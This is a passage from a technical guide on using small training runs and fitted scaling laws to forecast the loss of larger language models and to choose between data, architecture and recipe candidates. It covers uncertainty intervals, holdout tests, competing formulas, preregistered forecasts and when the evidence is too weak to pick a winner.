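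For the real ladders, the team searched for constants that matched or beat the standard fit's objective while giving the highest or lowest possible forecast at 300 times the largest run. Between these extremes, the implied compute for a given loss differed by the factors of 14 to 146 mentioned earlier. Better optimization would narrow these ranges somewhat, since the standard fits were not quite optimal. But branch and bound was too slow for five constants at such tight tolerances, so the team used a local search, which may have missed more extreme curves.

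A forecast error looks more alarming as a ratio of compute than as a difference in loss. In the three-run example, the error of 0.054 nats corresponds to a threefold difference in compute. The difference in loss is the relevant figure when choosing between candidates, and an error of 0.054 nats is already too large to tell A from B.

When the law depends only on compute, a developer can do a simple version of this check by fitting the straight line at many trial values of E and recording the objective and forecast for each. If fits that are equally good, given the measured noise, rank the candidates differently, the ladder does not provide enough evidence to choose between them.

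### Putting an interval on the forecast

Developers usually express the forecast's uncertainty with the bootstrap. They randomly sample the runs with replacement to build a set as large as the original, then refit the law and record the forecast. After perhaps 1,000 repetitions, the middle 90% of the forecasts serves as an interval. Every refit needs the full search, because stopping early produced the implausibly narrow interval in Hoffmann and colleagues' original fit.

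The bootstrap suits ladders with many runs. With only five runs, a third of the bootstrap samples leave out the largest one, so the interval mixes forecasts with different extrapolation factors. Simulating new data is better in that case. This involves adding random noise, of the size measured from repeated seeds, to the losses on the fitted curve, then refitting and repeating the process.

Some studies refit the scaling law on random subsets of the runs instead. *Predict before you train* (Uslu, Nachman and Ré, 2026), a study of particle physics models, used 100 random samples, each containing 80% of the runs. If such samples are drawn without replacement, they overlap so much that the forecasts vary only about half as much as they would between independent sets of runs. The developer should therefore roughly double the width of an interval made this way.

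Standard intervals also tend to be too narrow far from the data. *Conformalized Scaling Laws* simulated losses resembling those of the Pythia models and calculated nominal 95% intervals by ordinary least squares. At scales beyond the fitted runs, the intervals all contained the true losses at once only 61% of the time. Some shortfall is normal when several intervals must all be right, but the paper attributes the low coverage to assumptions that fail in extrapolation, such as normally distributed errors and a correct formula.

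A forecast also becomes less certain the further it extrapolates. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that the effect of uncertainty in the exponent grows with the logarithm of the extrapolation factor, and that estimating E adds more uncertainty. In the three-run example, the standard deviation of the forecast is 0.026 nats at ten times the largest run and 0.07 nats at a thousand times.

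### Holding out the largest runs

The most direct test of a fitted scaling law is to hold out the largest runs, fit the curve to the rest, and see how well it predicts the held-out results. If the developer holds out runs at random instead, most of them will fall between smaller and larger runs used in the fit, so the test will measure interpolation rather than extrapolation.

Videau and colleagues show how much the measured error depends on which runs are held out. On Meta's grid of 134 training runs, the Chinchilla law predicted randomly hidden runs with an average error of 0.81% and explained 99.2% of their variance. For three runs with more parameters and more tokens than any in the fit, the average error was 5.17%. The share of variance explained is a particularly weak test, because loss varies so much between the smallest and largest runs that almost any smooth falling curve explains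 most of it.

*Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) gives two examples of a better split between fitting and testing data. For Pythia, it fits the curve to the five smallest models, which have up to 1.4 billion parameters, and tests the forecast on the models with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion. For the Chinchilla data, it fits the curve to 221 runs with up to 4 billion parameters and tests the forecast on the 24 larger ones.

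The test should also extrapolate as far as the real forecast does, but this is seldom possible. A developer with runs from 10^18 to 10^21 FLOPs and a target of 10^23 must extrapolate by a factor of 100. Testing that distance would mean fitting only the runs up to 10^19, a much shorter ladder, so the test is somewhat pessimistic. Hiding only the last run tests a much easier forecast. A sensible compromise is to cut the ladder at several points and see how the error grows with distance. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, an online tool for exploring a later stage of training, lets the user do this with a slider, and its forecasts get worse as the user removes the largest of the small runs.

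After the test, the developer should refit the curve on all the runs, since the largest ones provide the most information about the target. If the developer used the held-out runs to choose among several formulas, the chosen formula's error on those runs will underestimate its forecasting error. An unbiased estimate then requires another run not used in the choice.

The signs of the errors matter as much as their sizes. Seed noise scatters errors on both sides of the curve. If the forecast is too low for all of the largest runs, the slope is probably changing, and the forecast for the target will be too low as well.

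### Which formula forecasts best

The Chinchilla law adds one term for model size and another for tokens, so the benefit of extra tokens is the same for a small model as for a large one. Videau and colleagues estimated from their data how that benefit changes with model size and found that it does change. Their Skaling law allows for this with one extra constant, k:

L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

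When k = 1, this is the Chinchilla law. The older Farseer law (2025) allows for the interaction by letting the constants of the token term depend on N, and has nine constants. Videau and colleagues fitted all three laws to Meta's grid and to the Farseer team's grid of 404 runs. The table gives the average error on held-out runs.

| Held-out runs | Chinchilla (5 constants) | Skaling (6) | Farseer (9) |
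|---|---|---|---|
| Meta grid, random runs | 0.81% | 0.33% | 1.66% |
| Meta grid, larger models | 0.83% | 0.39% | 0.90% |
| Meta grid, more tokens | 1.44% | 0.58% | 4.45% |
| Meta grid, beyond both | 5.17% | 0.70% | 3.98% |
| Farseer grid, random runs | 0.77% | 0.41% | 1.73% |
| Farseer grid, larger models | 1.48% | 0.47% | 2.37% |
| Farseer grid, more tokens | 1.98% | 0.88% | 4.13% |
| Farseer grid, beyond both | 2.46% | 2.31% | 2.43% |

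Skaling had the lowest error in every row, though in the last one the three laws are practically tied. The evidence for Skaling is good but comes from the team that proposed it. The farthest test on Meta's grid has only three runs, at about ten times the compute of the grid's largest run. The Farseer law may have done badly partly because nine constants are hard to fit, as Videau and colleagues acknowledge after trying several optimizers. On the original Chinchilla measurements, k was much closer to 1, and Skaling was only about as accurate as the Chinchilla law.

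Skaling's constants also show that a law can forecast well at moderate distances with a meaningless value of E. Fitted to the Farseer grid, the Chinchilla law gave an E of 0.45 and Skaling gave 0.03, although text certainly has more than 0.03 nats of unpredictability per token. When k is below 1, Skaling's reducible loss falls more slowly at large scale, so the formula can match the flattening of the data without a high floor. None of the runs was large enough to show whether the flattening came from this slower fall or from a high floor.

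A simple power law in compute predicts nearly as well as the best laws fitted across ratios when a developer compares all candidates at one ratio of tokens to parameters. Videau and colleagues divided the Farseer runs into 14 groups by that ratio, held out the eight runs with the most compute in each group, and fitted laws to the rest. Separate power laws for each group had an average error of 0.99%. The laws fitted to all groups at once had errors of 0.60% for Skaling, 0.80% for Farseer and 2.34% for Chinchilla. At ratios of 10 to 40, near the compute-optimal range, the separate power laws were the most accurate, with an error of 0.77%.

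A different extension, the broken power law, allows the slope to change with scale. Caballero and colleagues proposed a smooth version in 2022. With one break, it is

L(C) = E + aC^(−b)·(1 + (C/d)^(1/f))^(−cf)

The exponent changes from b to b + c around compute d, and f controls how gradual the change is. This formula could describe the artificial ladder that misled the standard law, but it has six constants, and a ladder of five or six scales cannot determine them. It also cannot predict a break beyond the largest small run, because the data would contain no information about d or c. Videau and colleagues did not include it in their comparison. A broken power law is more useful for warning about the simpler fit than for forecasting, unless a developer has many scales and sees a clear bend in the residuals.

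### Learned corrections to the curve

A developer can fit a simple formula and use a general-purpose predictor to estimate its errors, or residuals, instead of looking for a better formula. *Meta Models* (Li and Liu, 2026) does this with TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on many artificial tables. TabPFN takes a table of past runs, with their settings and residuals, and predicts the residual for a new run without further training. Adding this residual to the fitted curve's prediction gives the forecast.

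Li and Liu tested the method on Marin's Delphi suite. They used the 81 smaller runs as the table and the seven larger ones, at 10^21, 10^22 and 10^23 FLOPs, as the test. They measured the average error in nats on Paloma, a collection of varied texts.

| Forecast method | Average error on seven larger runs (nats) |
|---|---|
| Chinchilla law plus TabPFN | 0.009 |
| Delphi team's own earlier forecast | 0.018 |
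| TabPFN alone | 0.053 |
| Chinchilla law alone | 0.149 |

The combination worked far better than either part alone. But Li and Liu made these forecasts after the results were public, and the error grew more than fivefold between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOPs, where it reached 0.032 nats. The table also shows that accuracy depends heavily on the fitting method, since the Delphi team's method was eight times as accurate as a plain Chinchilla fit to the same ladder.

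On two larger collections of runs with varied optimizer settings, the learned correction helped most within the range of model sizes in its training data. There it reduced the average error from 0.029 to 0.008 nats on one collection and from 0.023 to 0.006 on the other. For larger models, the error fell only from 0.021 to 0.018 and from 0.026 to 0.023. The correction seems to learn mainly how hyperparameters affect the loss, which a plain scaling law leaves out, and less about the effect of greater scale.

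The DataDecide results are closer to the choice a developer faces. Given runs of up to 530 million parameters on all 25 datasets, TabPFN forecast the losses of the 750-million- and 1-billion-parameter models with an average error of 0.018. The error was 0.112 when the input did not identify the dataset used in each run. The input included small runs on every dataset in the test, so these results do not show that TabPFN can forecast losses for a new dataset without small runs on it.

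In August 2026, Li and Liu also recorded advance predictions for the Marin Hero Run, a model with 535 billion parameters, of which about 23 billion are active for each token. On the next 14 measurements, TabPFN's average error was 0.022 nats, compared with 0.058 for Marin's official scaling law. However, TabPFN had also seen the first 3.84% of the run. With only the four smaller runs that the official law used, its error was 0.079, so the official law was more accurate on equal information. The official law has just two free constants, because Marin fixed E at 1.5. When Li and Liu checked on 24 September, the public log listed the run as crashed just under 15% of the way through, so neither forecast of the final loss had been tested.

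### Forecasts made before the result

A forecast recorded in advance is stronger evidence than a fit to finished runs, because nobody can adjust the formula after seeing the result. The best-known early example is OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's final loss on a private collection of code. OpenAI fitted a power law plus a constant to models trained with up to 10,000 times less compute, and made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from that run. In its 2023 report, OpenAI called the forecast highly accurate and showed the final loss close to the curve, but gave no numerical error or details of the small runs, so others cannot tell what made the forecast work.

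Delphi is much more open. Marin published the recipe, the models and the data behind its figures. The team trained the 81 small runs at seven compute budgets from 3 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^20 FLOPs. The preregistered forecast that came within 0.2% was for a run at 10^23 FLOPs, about 300 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. Together, the 81 runs used roughly 8% of the target run's compute, assuming they were spread evenly over the seven budgets.

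The Delphi recipe removes many of the causes of bad forecasts described in earlier sections:

- Every model has the same Qwen 3 architecture, tokenizer and mixture of web text, code and mathematics.
- The learning rate rises over the first 10% of each run and falls to zero over the last 20%, so every loss comes from a finished run.
- The optimizer, AdamH, keeps each main weight matrix at the overall magnitude it had at initialization. Weight decay then has no effect, and the team has one fewer hyperparameter to tune.
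- A fixed rule sets the learning rate for each model. One part of it multiplies the rate by (T₀/T)^0.3, where T is the number of training tokens and T₀ is 2.5 billion. This factor is 0.74 for a small run on 7 billion tokens and 0.19 for the target run on 628 billion.

Because the same rule covers every scale, the target run is in effect one more step on the ladder. This isn't guaranteed for a candidate that uses a new optimizer or whose developers retune it by hand at each size. The target was also trained on about 25 tokens per parameter, close to the usual compute-optimal ratio, so the result provides little evidence about heavily over-trained models.

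One accurate forecast can also be partly luck. The three-run ladder above has a forecast error with a standard deviation of 0.07 nats, yet its forecast would land within 0.2% of the true loss about one time in twenty. Delphi's larger ladder is certainly better than that, but we can't tell how much better from a single target run. Its 81 runs also form one of the four ladders for which Mlodozeniec and Frei found curves that fit equally well but gave very different forecasts, so the accuracy depended on the team's choice of curve as well as on its careful training.

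Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, reports another preregistered forecast from the same project, a loss of 2.252 for a model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active for each token. The run finished with a lower loss than forecast.

Uslu and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla law to 136 small runs of a model that classifies particle collisions, then tested its forecasts on five larger models trained with 5 to 113 times the compute of the largest small run. The forecast errors ranged from 0.02% to 0.66%. Any value of E from 0 to about 0.2 fitted their data equally well, but this uncertainty evidently had little effect on forecasts over that range of compute.

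Those percentages look less impressive because choosing among the models would require forecasting small differences in loss. The five models' measured losses ranged only from 0.786 down to 0.758. The largest forecast error, 0.005, was about as large as the improvement from the 126-million-parameter model to the 397-million-parameter model, which used three times the compute.

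## Choosing between candidates from their fitted curves

After fitting a curve to each candidate's ladder of runs, the developer still has to decide how to compare the candidates. Developers use four rules, which can lead to different choices from the same runs.

- Rank the candidates by their measured loss at one small scale. This takes the least compute and involves no extrapolation, but it assumes that the order stays the same at full scale.
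- Extrapolate each curve to the target run's compute and choose the lowest forecast. This can foresee a change in the order, but it magnifies errors in the small runs.
- Subtract a baseline's loss from each candidate's loss at small scale and forecast that gap. Errors common to both runs cancel before they can grow, though the developer learns nothing about the final loss itself.
- Compare how much compute each candidate needs to reach the same loss. The developer can weigh this ratio against differences in speed or memory use, but small errors in loss become large errors in compute.

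### Two curves that cross

Suppose two new candidates follow these curves, with x again standing for compute in units of 10^18 FLOPs:

A: L = 1.90 + 1.60x^(−0.14)

B: L = 1.90 + 1.50x^(−0.12)

A is the recipe from the three-run example in the previous section. B starts with a lower loss but improves more slowly. The last column of the table shows how much compute B needs to match A's loss, as a multiple of A's compute.

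| x | Loss of A | Loss of B | Lead of A | Compute B needs to match A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.500 | 3.400 | −0.100 | 0.58 times |
| 10 | 3.059 | 3.038 | −0.021 | 0.86 times |
| 100 | 2.740 | 2.763 | 0.023 | 1.26 times |
| 100,000 | 2.219 | 2.277 | 0.058 | 4.0 times |

A developer who ranks the candidates by their curves would pick B at x = 1 or x = 10, but A at x = 100. The size of the gap shows that the ranking may reverse before it does, since B's lead at x = 10 is only a fifth of its lead at x = 1.

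The curves cross where the reducible losses are equal, so x^0.02 = 1.60/1.50, which gives x = 25. This point is very sensitive to the exponents, because solving for x means raising 1.60/1.50 to the power 1/0.02, or 50. If B's exponent were 0.13 instead of 0.12, the crossing would move from 25 to about 635. A forecast of where two curves cross is therefore much less reliable than either curve.

On these curves, the compute ratio equals 0.58x^(1/6), so it grows by 47% with every tenfold increase in compute, whereas the gap in loss starts to shrink again at about x = 56,000 because both candidates approach the same floor. But the ratio is more sensitive to noise. At the target, an error of 0.01 nats in one of the losses would change the ratio from 4.0 to 3.1 or 5.2.

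Noise can easily spoil the comparison of extrapolated losses. In the previous section, raising A's measured loss at x = 100 by 0.01 raised its forecast to 2.273, which cuts its lead over B from 0.058 to about 0.004. An error that makes one of B's small runs look worse can even reverse the choice in B's favor. If B's measured loss at x = 10 were 0.01 too high, its fitted curve would flatten later and its forecast would fall to 2.196, below A's.

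The next table assumes one run of each candidate at x = 1, 10 and 100, with independent seed noise of 0.008 nats in each run. The figures for the extrapolated forecasts are approximate.

| Rule | Expected lead of A | Standard deviation | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank at x = 10 | −0.021 | 0.011 | 3% |
| Rank at x = 100 | 0.023 | 0.011 | 98% |
| Extrapolate, separate floor for each curve | 0.058 | 0.106 | about 70% |
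| Extrapolate, one floor fitted to both curves | 0.058 | 0.015 | over 99.9% |

Ranking at the largest scale works better here than extrapolating with separate floors, even though it ignores two of each candidate's three runs. That ranking would fail if the curves crossed at x = 1,000 instead of 25. Fitting one common floor removes most of the noise, and its value hardly matters. If the developer fixed it at 1.80 for both curves instead of the true 1.90, A's forecast lead would be 0.064 instead of 0.058. But the extra certainty comes from assuming that the floors are equal, which the developer can't test with three runs per candidate.

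### Ranking datasets at a single scale

DataDecide is a large public test of ranking at one scale. The order of its 25 datasets at 150 million parameters correctly predicted the better dataset at 1 billion for about 80% of pairs. The better dataset was the one with the higher average benchmark score over its three runs at 1 billion. Magnusson and colleagues trained three seeds for every dataset and size, from 4 million parameters upward, for a total of 1,050 models, but they trained all three seeds to the end only at the largest size. The datasets included well-known web collections, mixtures of them, and versions with different filtering or with some sources removed.

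The accuracy of these rankings rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the compute spent on the small runs. An unfinished run of a larger model was about as informative as a finished run of a smaller model that used the same compute.

The team compared ranking candidates at a single model size with eight ways of fitting and extrapolating scaling laws. They fitted each law to several sets of model sizes, starting with the three smallest and adding larger ones, and also tried dropping the smallest. None of the eight led to better decisions than single-size ranking with the same compute. The most accurate of them had an average relative error of 5.6% at 1 billion parameters. A power law with no floor did as well as one with a floor.

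The invented example suggests why extrapolation did not help. Training a whole ladder of models takes more compute than training only the largest one, and estimating a separate floor for each dataset adds noise. Magnusson and colleagues also fitted each law to runs from a single seed but averaged single-scale ranking over three attempts.

The team itself points out that a ranking at one scale cannot predict a crossing between that scale and the target, so crossings limit how accurate the ranking can be. The 80% result implies that few of the pairs really changed order. However, the measured trends crossed often, and the team could not easily tell real crossings from noise. For some datasets, the largest models' scores had a standard deviation across seeds of up to 2 percentage points on most benchmarks. A better scaling law could in principle beat the single-scale ranking.

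The test also extrapolated by a factor of only about 50. A developer may have to extrapolate much further, and the curves are more likely to cross over a longer range. Every run had the same ratio of tokens to parameters, so the test doesn't cover pairs like the recipes P and Q described earlier, whose order depends on that ratio.

#### Datasets that need different learning rates

Another objection is that DataDecide set the learning rate and batch size by a rule based on model size and used the same values for every dataset. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, argue that the best dataset is the one that gives the lowest loss after the settings are tuned for it, because the team that trains the full-scale model will do that tuning. DataDecide's small and large runs followed the same rule, so a dataset that happened to suit the rule could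 do well at both scales. The 80% may therefore be too optimistic for a developer who retunes.

Wang and colleagues found that a slight change in the learning rate changed which of two datasets gave the better model. They trained 125-million-parameter models on DCLM, a filtered web dataset, and on a version from which they had removed more repetitive text. Averaged over three seeds, DCLM was better at the lower of two typical learning rates, and the stricter version was better at the higher one.

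Their explanation starts from a single training step. If η is the learning rate, the step changes the loss on the test text by about

−η(v · g) + (η²/2)gᵀHg

where g is the gradient on the training text, v is the gradient on the test text, and H describes the curvature of the test loss. The first term measures how far a step that helps on the training text also helps on the test text. The second depends on curvature and grows with the square of the learning rate. At a very low rate only the first term matters, but at an ordinary rate the second can be large enough to reverse the order of two datasets.

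They therefore propose training the small models at a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, typically 10^−5 to 10^−6. They tested this on 23 datasets, using larger models that they tuned separately for each dataset. For all three kinds of small model, the correlation with the large-model ranking rose from below 0.75 at ordinary learning rates to above 0.92 at low ones.

They also measured regret for a developer who keeps a shortlist, defined as the loss gap between the best dataset overall and the best one on the list. With ordinary learning rates and a short list, this regret could exceed 0.25 nats, more than ten times the gap in the first section's example. Low learning rates consistently reduced it.

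The method is of limited use for a ladder because a model trained at such a low learning rate learns little. Its loss is useful for ranking datasets but not for forecasting the loss of a properly trained model. The test also favored the method in one respect, because ten of the 23 datasets were mixtures or subsets of a collection called the Pile, and the main measure was the loss on held-out text from the Pile. According to the team, training at a very low rate mainly measures how closely the training text resembles the test text. The largest models had 1 billion parameters, as in DataDecide, and no run repeated its data.

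### Architectures whose order changes with scale

Changes in ranking are easier to find among architectures, which can differ more in how they scale. For *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), Tay, Dehghani and colleagues trained more than 100 models from ten architectures, with 15 million to 40 billion parameters. The table gives the pretraining losses for four of the architectures. The Evolved Transformer's design came from an automated search. The convolutional model and MLP-Mixer replace some or all of the transformer's attention mechanism with simpler ways of combining information across the text.

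| Size | Standard transformer | Evolved Transformer | Lightweight convolutions | MLP-Mixer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 2.47 | 2.45 | 2.50 | not given |
| Small | 2.02 | 2.04 | 2.10 | 2.15 |
| Base | 1.75 | 1.79 | 1.95 | 1.90 |
| Large | 1.61 | 1.62 | 1.76 | 1.73 |
| XL | 1.49 | 1.55 | 1.75 | 1.61 |

The Evolved Transformer was 0.02 nats better than the standard transformer at the smallest size and 0.06 nats worse at the largest. The early lead is weak evidence that the curves cross, because the smallest Evolved Transformer was a little larger than the standard transformer it was compared with. The convolutional model and MLP-Mixer give a clearer example of a crossing. At the small size, the convolutional model was 0.05 nats better with almost the same compute per step. At the largest size, MLP-Mixer was 0.14 nats better, although it used less compute per step.

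Tay and colleagues also fitted a straight line to each architecture's results and found that the standard transformer improved fastest with compute, though it was not the best at every scale. They advise caution about spending an expensive run on a design that drastically changes the attention mechanism. However, they trained every model for the same number of steps, so the larger models saw less text per parameter. They also used the same type of learning-rate schedule for every model, and some of the differences may come from settings that suited the standard transformer better.

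Training settings cause some crossings. Xiao (2024), in *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning*, describes three cases and can explain two of them. In one, a constant learning rate and a rate set lower for wider networks gave nearly the same loss up to a width of 1,024. Beyond that, the width-dependent rate gave a lower loss, and the gap kept growing with width. In another, a recipe based on μP, the method described earlier for carrying settings to larger models, did better at small scale but worse at larger scale, probably because this version of μP assumes a fixed number of training steps, while compute-optimal runs take more steps as models grow.

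The third case is a direct test of choosing by extrapolated loss. Xiao compared a standard recipe with one that changed the activation function, widened some layers, quadrupled the weight decay and rescaled each gradient before the optimizer used it. The changed recipe was better at small scale. Xiao fitted a power law plus a constant to five runs of each recipe, each using up to 40 × 10^18 FLOPs, and extrapolated the curves to more compute. The changed recipe's loss deviated from its forecast at about 300 × 10^18 FLOPs, roughly ten times the largest fitted run, and the standard recipe's at about 1,000 × 10^18, roughly 30 times.

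The curves correctly forecast that the standard recipe would overtake the other, but they put the crossing at 4,000 to 5,000 × 10^18 FLOPs, and it happened at 200 to 300 × 10^18. A developer with a target of 1,000 × 10^18 who trusted the forecast would have trained the worse recipe. Xiao did not find the cause of this crossing. The fits were simple, with three constants for five runs, so a better-designed ladder might have given a more accurate forecast. But an error this large is unsurprising, because the crossing point depends strongly on the exponents.

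Even much more careful ladders can misjudge the gap between candidates. In *ArchSpace*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) set out a public procedure for comparing architectures and tested it on two baselines, modeled on Qwen3.5 and OLMo 3. They tuned the learning rate and batch size at five compute budgets from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOPs, fitted a law to each baseline, and forecast the losses of four runs with up to about ten times more compute. All four forecasts were within 0.5% of the actual loss, but both were too high for Qwen3.5 and both were too low for OLMo 3. For the larger run of each baseline, the errors were 0.008 and 0.012 nats. Because they are in opposite directions, they would add up to an error of 0.02 nats in the predicted gap between the baselines. This is only a rough guide because the two runs used different amounts of compute.

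Besides the ladder, the procedure requires a comparison between 1-billion-parameter models trained on about 150 billion tokens, which is far more text per parameter than in the ladder. For the two baselines, the fitted laws correctly predicted that Qwen3.5 would lead at that scale, but the predicted lead of about 0.026 nats was only about half the measured lead of 0.050.

### Whether the candidates share a floor

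In the invented example, a common floor turned an unreliable forecast into a nearly certain one. Lourie and colleagues encountered the same issue with real models when they compared pre-norm and post-norm, the two placements of normalization layers described earlier. They fitted each architecture's law to models with 4 million and 34 million parameters and tested it at 134 million.

Pre-norm was better over the range of sizes trained. When the laws were extrapolated, post-norm overtook it at a scale beyond any of the runs if each law had its own floor, but pre-norm stayed ahead if both laws shared one. The test at 134 million parameters did not show which assumption was right, because both versions of the laws forecast about equally well there.

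Lourie and colleagues chose pre-norm because its fitted curve was better than post-norm's near the measured runs, where the laws were most reliable, and because post-norm was harder to tune at every stage. Their choice agrees with current practice. The field took nearly three years to settle the question with larger experiments and theory, while Lourie and colleagues used about as much compute as a handful of 1-billion-parameter runs. But they already knew the accepted answer, so their result is weaker evidence for the method than a correct choice made before the answer was known.

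In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) compared eight transformer variants using a common loss floor. They trained a ladder of models for each variant, with about 10^18 to 10^20 FLOPs. They estimated the floor from the standard transformer alone, subtracted it from every variant's losses, and fitted a straight line to the logarithms, which left only a slope and a height to estimate for each variant.

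Chen and colleagues report the results as compute multipliers, meaning how many times more compute the standard transformer needs to reach the same loss as a variant. The best variant deepens the network partway through training by copying its middle layers. Its multiplier rose from 1.30 at 10^18 FLOPs to 1.55 at 10^20, while a variant that was deeper from the start stayed near 1.08. They calculated these multipliers by interpolating between measured runs, so the multipliers do not depend on the floor.

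Their projection that the best variant's multiplier will reach 2.7 at 10^25 FLOPs is much less certain, because it does depend on the common floor and extends the lines by about five orders of magnitude. They tested part of the projection by training a 7.4-billion-parameter version of the variant with eight times the compute of the largest fitted run. Its loss was 0.03 nats below the forecast. This is encouraging for the variant, but their multiplier of 1.8 at that scale still relies on an extrapolated curve for the standard transformer.

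They also found that tuning can skew a comparison even when the floor is right. When they trained a simpler variant with the standard transformer's settings, its loss rose by 0.0078 nats in one of the smaller models, about as much as the seed noise that Kim and colleagues measured. Over the whole ladder, using those settings eliminated the variant's advantage in slope.

A common floor is a reasonable assumption for architectures that share the same training text and the same test text. It is harder to justify when the candidates are datasets. If a dataset differs from the test text, even a model of unlimited size trained on an unlimited amount of that data would have some extra loss, and how much varies between datasets.

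### Forecasting the gap directly

Wesanekar and colleagues, whose work on Meta's recommendation models came up in the first section, avoid floors altogether because they forecast only the gap from a baseline. If a small run of the changed model ends at loss ℓ and the baseline's ends at ℓ₀, the relative gap is

Δ = (ℓ − ℓ₀)/ℓ₀

They tested the method on two models that predict what users will click on or buy. To make the small versions, they reduced the data and parts of the model, such as the tables that represent users and items. They used only one reduced scale for each model, so they did not fit a curve of the gap against compute. Besides using the small-scale gap itself as the forecast, they tried a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an uncertainty with each prediction. It uses past training curves to predict where the loss of a small run will settle.

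They measured the noise floor as the standard deviation between repeated runs of the baseline and expressed the forecast errors as multiples of it.

| Model and output | Changes tested | Error using the small-scale gap | Error using the Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model, clicks | 14 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Larger model, clicks (first output) | 7 | 2.15 | 0.70 |
| Larger model, clicks (second output) | 7 | 1.75 | 0.75 |
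| Larger model, purchases and similar actions | 7 | 0.95 | 0.85 |

For the first model, the simple method was already accurate to within the noise, and the statistical model improved on it by much less than the uncertainty in either method's error. The statistical model cut the errors for clicks by more than half on the larger model. Even so, the rank correlation between forecast and actual gaps was only 0.71. Seven changes ranked at random would reach that value about one time in twenty.

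The small runs took 88% less compute than full-scale runs for the first model and 79% less for the larger one. These figures leave out the compute for the earlier full-scale experiments that the team needed to choose a good way of shrinking each model and to train the statistical model. A developer who trains one language model can't spread that compute over many tests, as a company that tests many changes to the same product can.

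The team also checked how often the small-scale gap had the wrong sign. For the first model, this happened in fewer than 10% of cases, mostly for changes whose true effect was smaller than the noise. They recommend rejecting any way of shrinking the model that reverses the sign in more than 15% to 20% of past cases. A language-model developer can apply the same test to an old ladder by counting the pairs of candidates that changed order between a small rung and the largest one.

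### When to make no choice yet

Each of these rules always produces a winner, even when the evidence is too weak to support one, so the developer needs a threshold below which the comparison counts as a tie. Wesanekar and colleagues apply a threshold to single forecasts. If the Gaussian process's prediction is too uncertain, they discard it and run the change at full scale.

The developer should base the threshold on the uncertainty in the forecast gap. To estimate this uncertainty, the developer can run the noise simulation described in the previous section, refitting both curves each time and recording the gap between their forecasts. If the original forecast gap is more than about twice the standard deviation of the simulated gaps, the leader is probably the better candidate. Otherwise the developer should abstain. This calculation covers only noise, so the developer should also measure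 the error in the predicted gap at a held-out rung, and use that error instead if it is larger.

In the example with separate floors, A's forecast lead is 0.058 with a standard deviation of 0.106, so the developer should not choose from this forecast. Training both candidates at x = 1,000 would lower the standard deviation to 0.038 and raise the chance of choosing A from about 70% to 94%. The two extra runs would take 2% of the target run's compute.

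Running eight seeds at each of the original three scales would also give a standard deviation of 0.038, with about three quarters of the additional compute that the larger rung needs. Adding the larger rung is usually better, because more seeds at x = 100 would not show whether the slope changes or a setting stops working in larger models. The larger rung also gives the developer evidence besides the forecast, since A's measured lead at x = 1,000 would be about 0.046, four times its standard deviation. The forecast lead would be 1.5 times its standard deviation, still short of the threshold. But choosing A would be reasonable, because A would lead at the largest rung and the gap would have moved in its favor at every step.

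Running more seeds is the better choice when the candidates' curves seem to be parallel and the developer only needs to know which is lower. The developer can work out how many seeds are needed with the calculation given earlier.

Sometimes the gap between candidates is too small to be worth measuring. Suppose two candidates differ by 0.001 nats at every scale. On A's curve, that gap is equivalent to about 2% of the target run's compute. To measure it at x = 100 with a standard deviation of half its size, the developer would need 512 seeds of each candidate, which would take slightly more compute than the target run. The developer would do better to choose on other grounds, such as which candidate is easier to tune, has fewer loss spikes or takes less compute to run once trained.

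## Forecasting benchmark accuracy instead of loss

Most comparisons so far have ranked candidates by loss, but developers usually want a model that answers questions, writes code or solves problems well. In December 2026, Anthropic argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity, the exponential of the loss, misses much of what makes models capable. A developer can instead forecast accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with known answers. Accuracy is closer to what the developer wants, but noisier than loss and harder to extrapolate.

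### When loss is a good stand-in for ability

Models trained on the same dataset to the same loss tend to get similar benchmark scores, even if one is larger and the other was trained on more text. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found in *LLMs on the Line* (2025) that the relationship between loss and benchmark scores depends mainly on the pretraining data, while model size, optimizer settings and even architecture make little difference. If all the candidates share a dataset, ranking them by loss is therefore usually enough.

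Loss is a much worse guide when the candidates are datasets. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) compares models that Gadre and colleagues had trained on C4, which is filtered web text, and on RedPajama, which also contains books and code. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short text, models from both collections had the same accuracy when they had the same loss on held-out C4 text. But when loss was measured on computer code, the C4 models were much more accurate than RedPajama models with the same loss. RedPajama's code probably lowers its models' loss on code without helping them continue everyday stories. On CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, changing the held-out text reversed which collection seemed better.

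Researchers agree less about architectures. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, argues that loss is unreliable for comparing them. State-space models such as Mamba, which carry a compressed summary of the text instead of looking back at every token, often have a lower loss early in training because they memorize quickly, but do poorly on complex reasoning. Mayilvahanan's team found little difference between Mamba and ordinary transformers, so whether loss is reliable may depend on which skills the benchmarks test. A developer comparing very different architectures should check at least one reasoning benchmark as well as the loss.

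### Two steps from scale to accuracy

OpenAI made an early forecast of this kind for GPT-4. It fitted a power law to smaller models' average log pass rate on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and extrapolated from models trained with up to 1,000 times less compute. The average followed a smooth curve, although performance on some individual problems got worse with scale before it improved. Gadre and colleagues later forecast the average error over 17 tasks from the loss on C4, because results on individual tasks were too erratic to predict.

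Meta forecast Llama 3's accuracy on a single benchmark in two steps, first predicting how likely the model was to produce the correct answers and then converting that likelihood into accuracy. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to eight benchmarks. Its first step fits the Chinchilla law to the task loss, L, instead of the ordinary loss.

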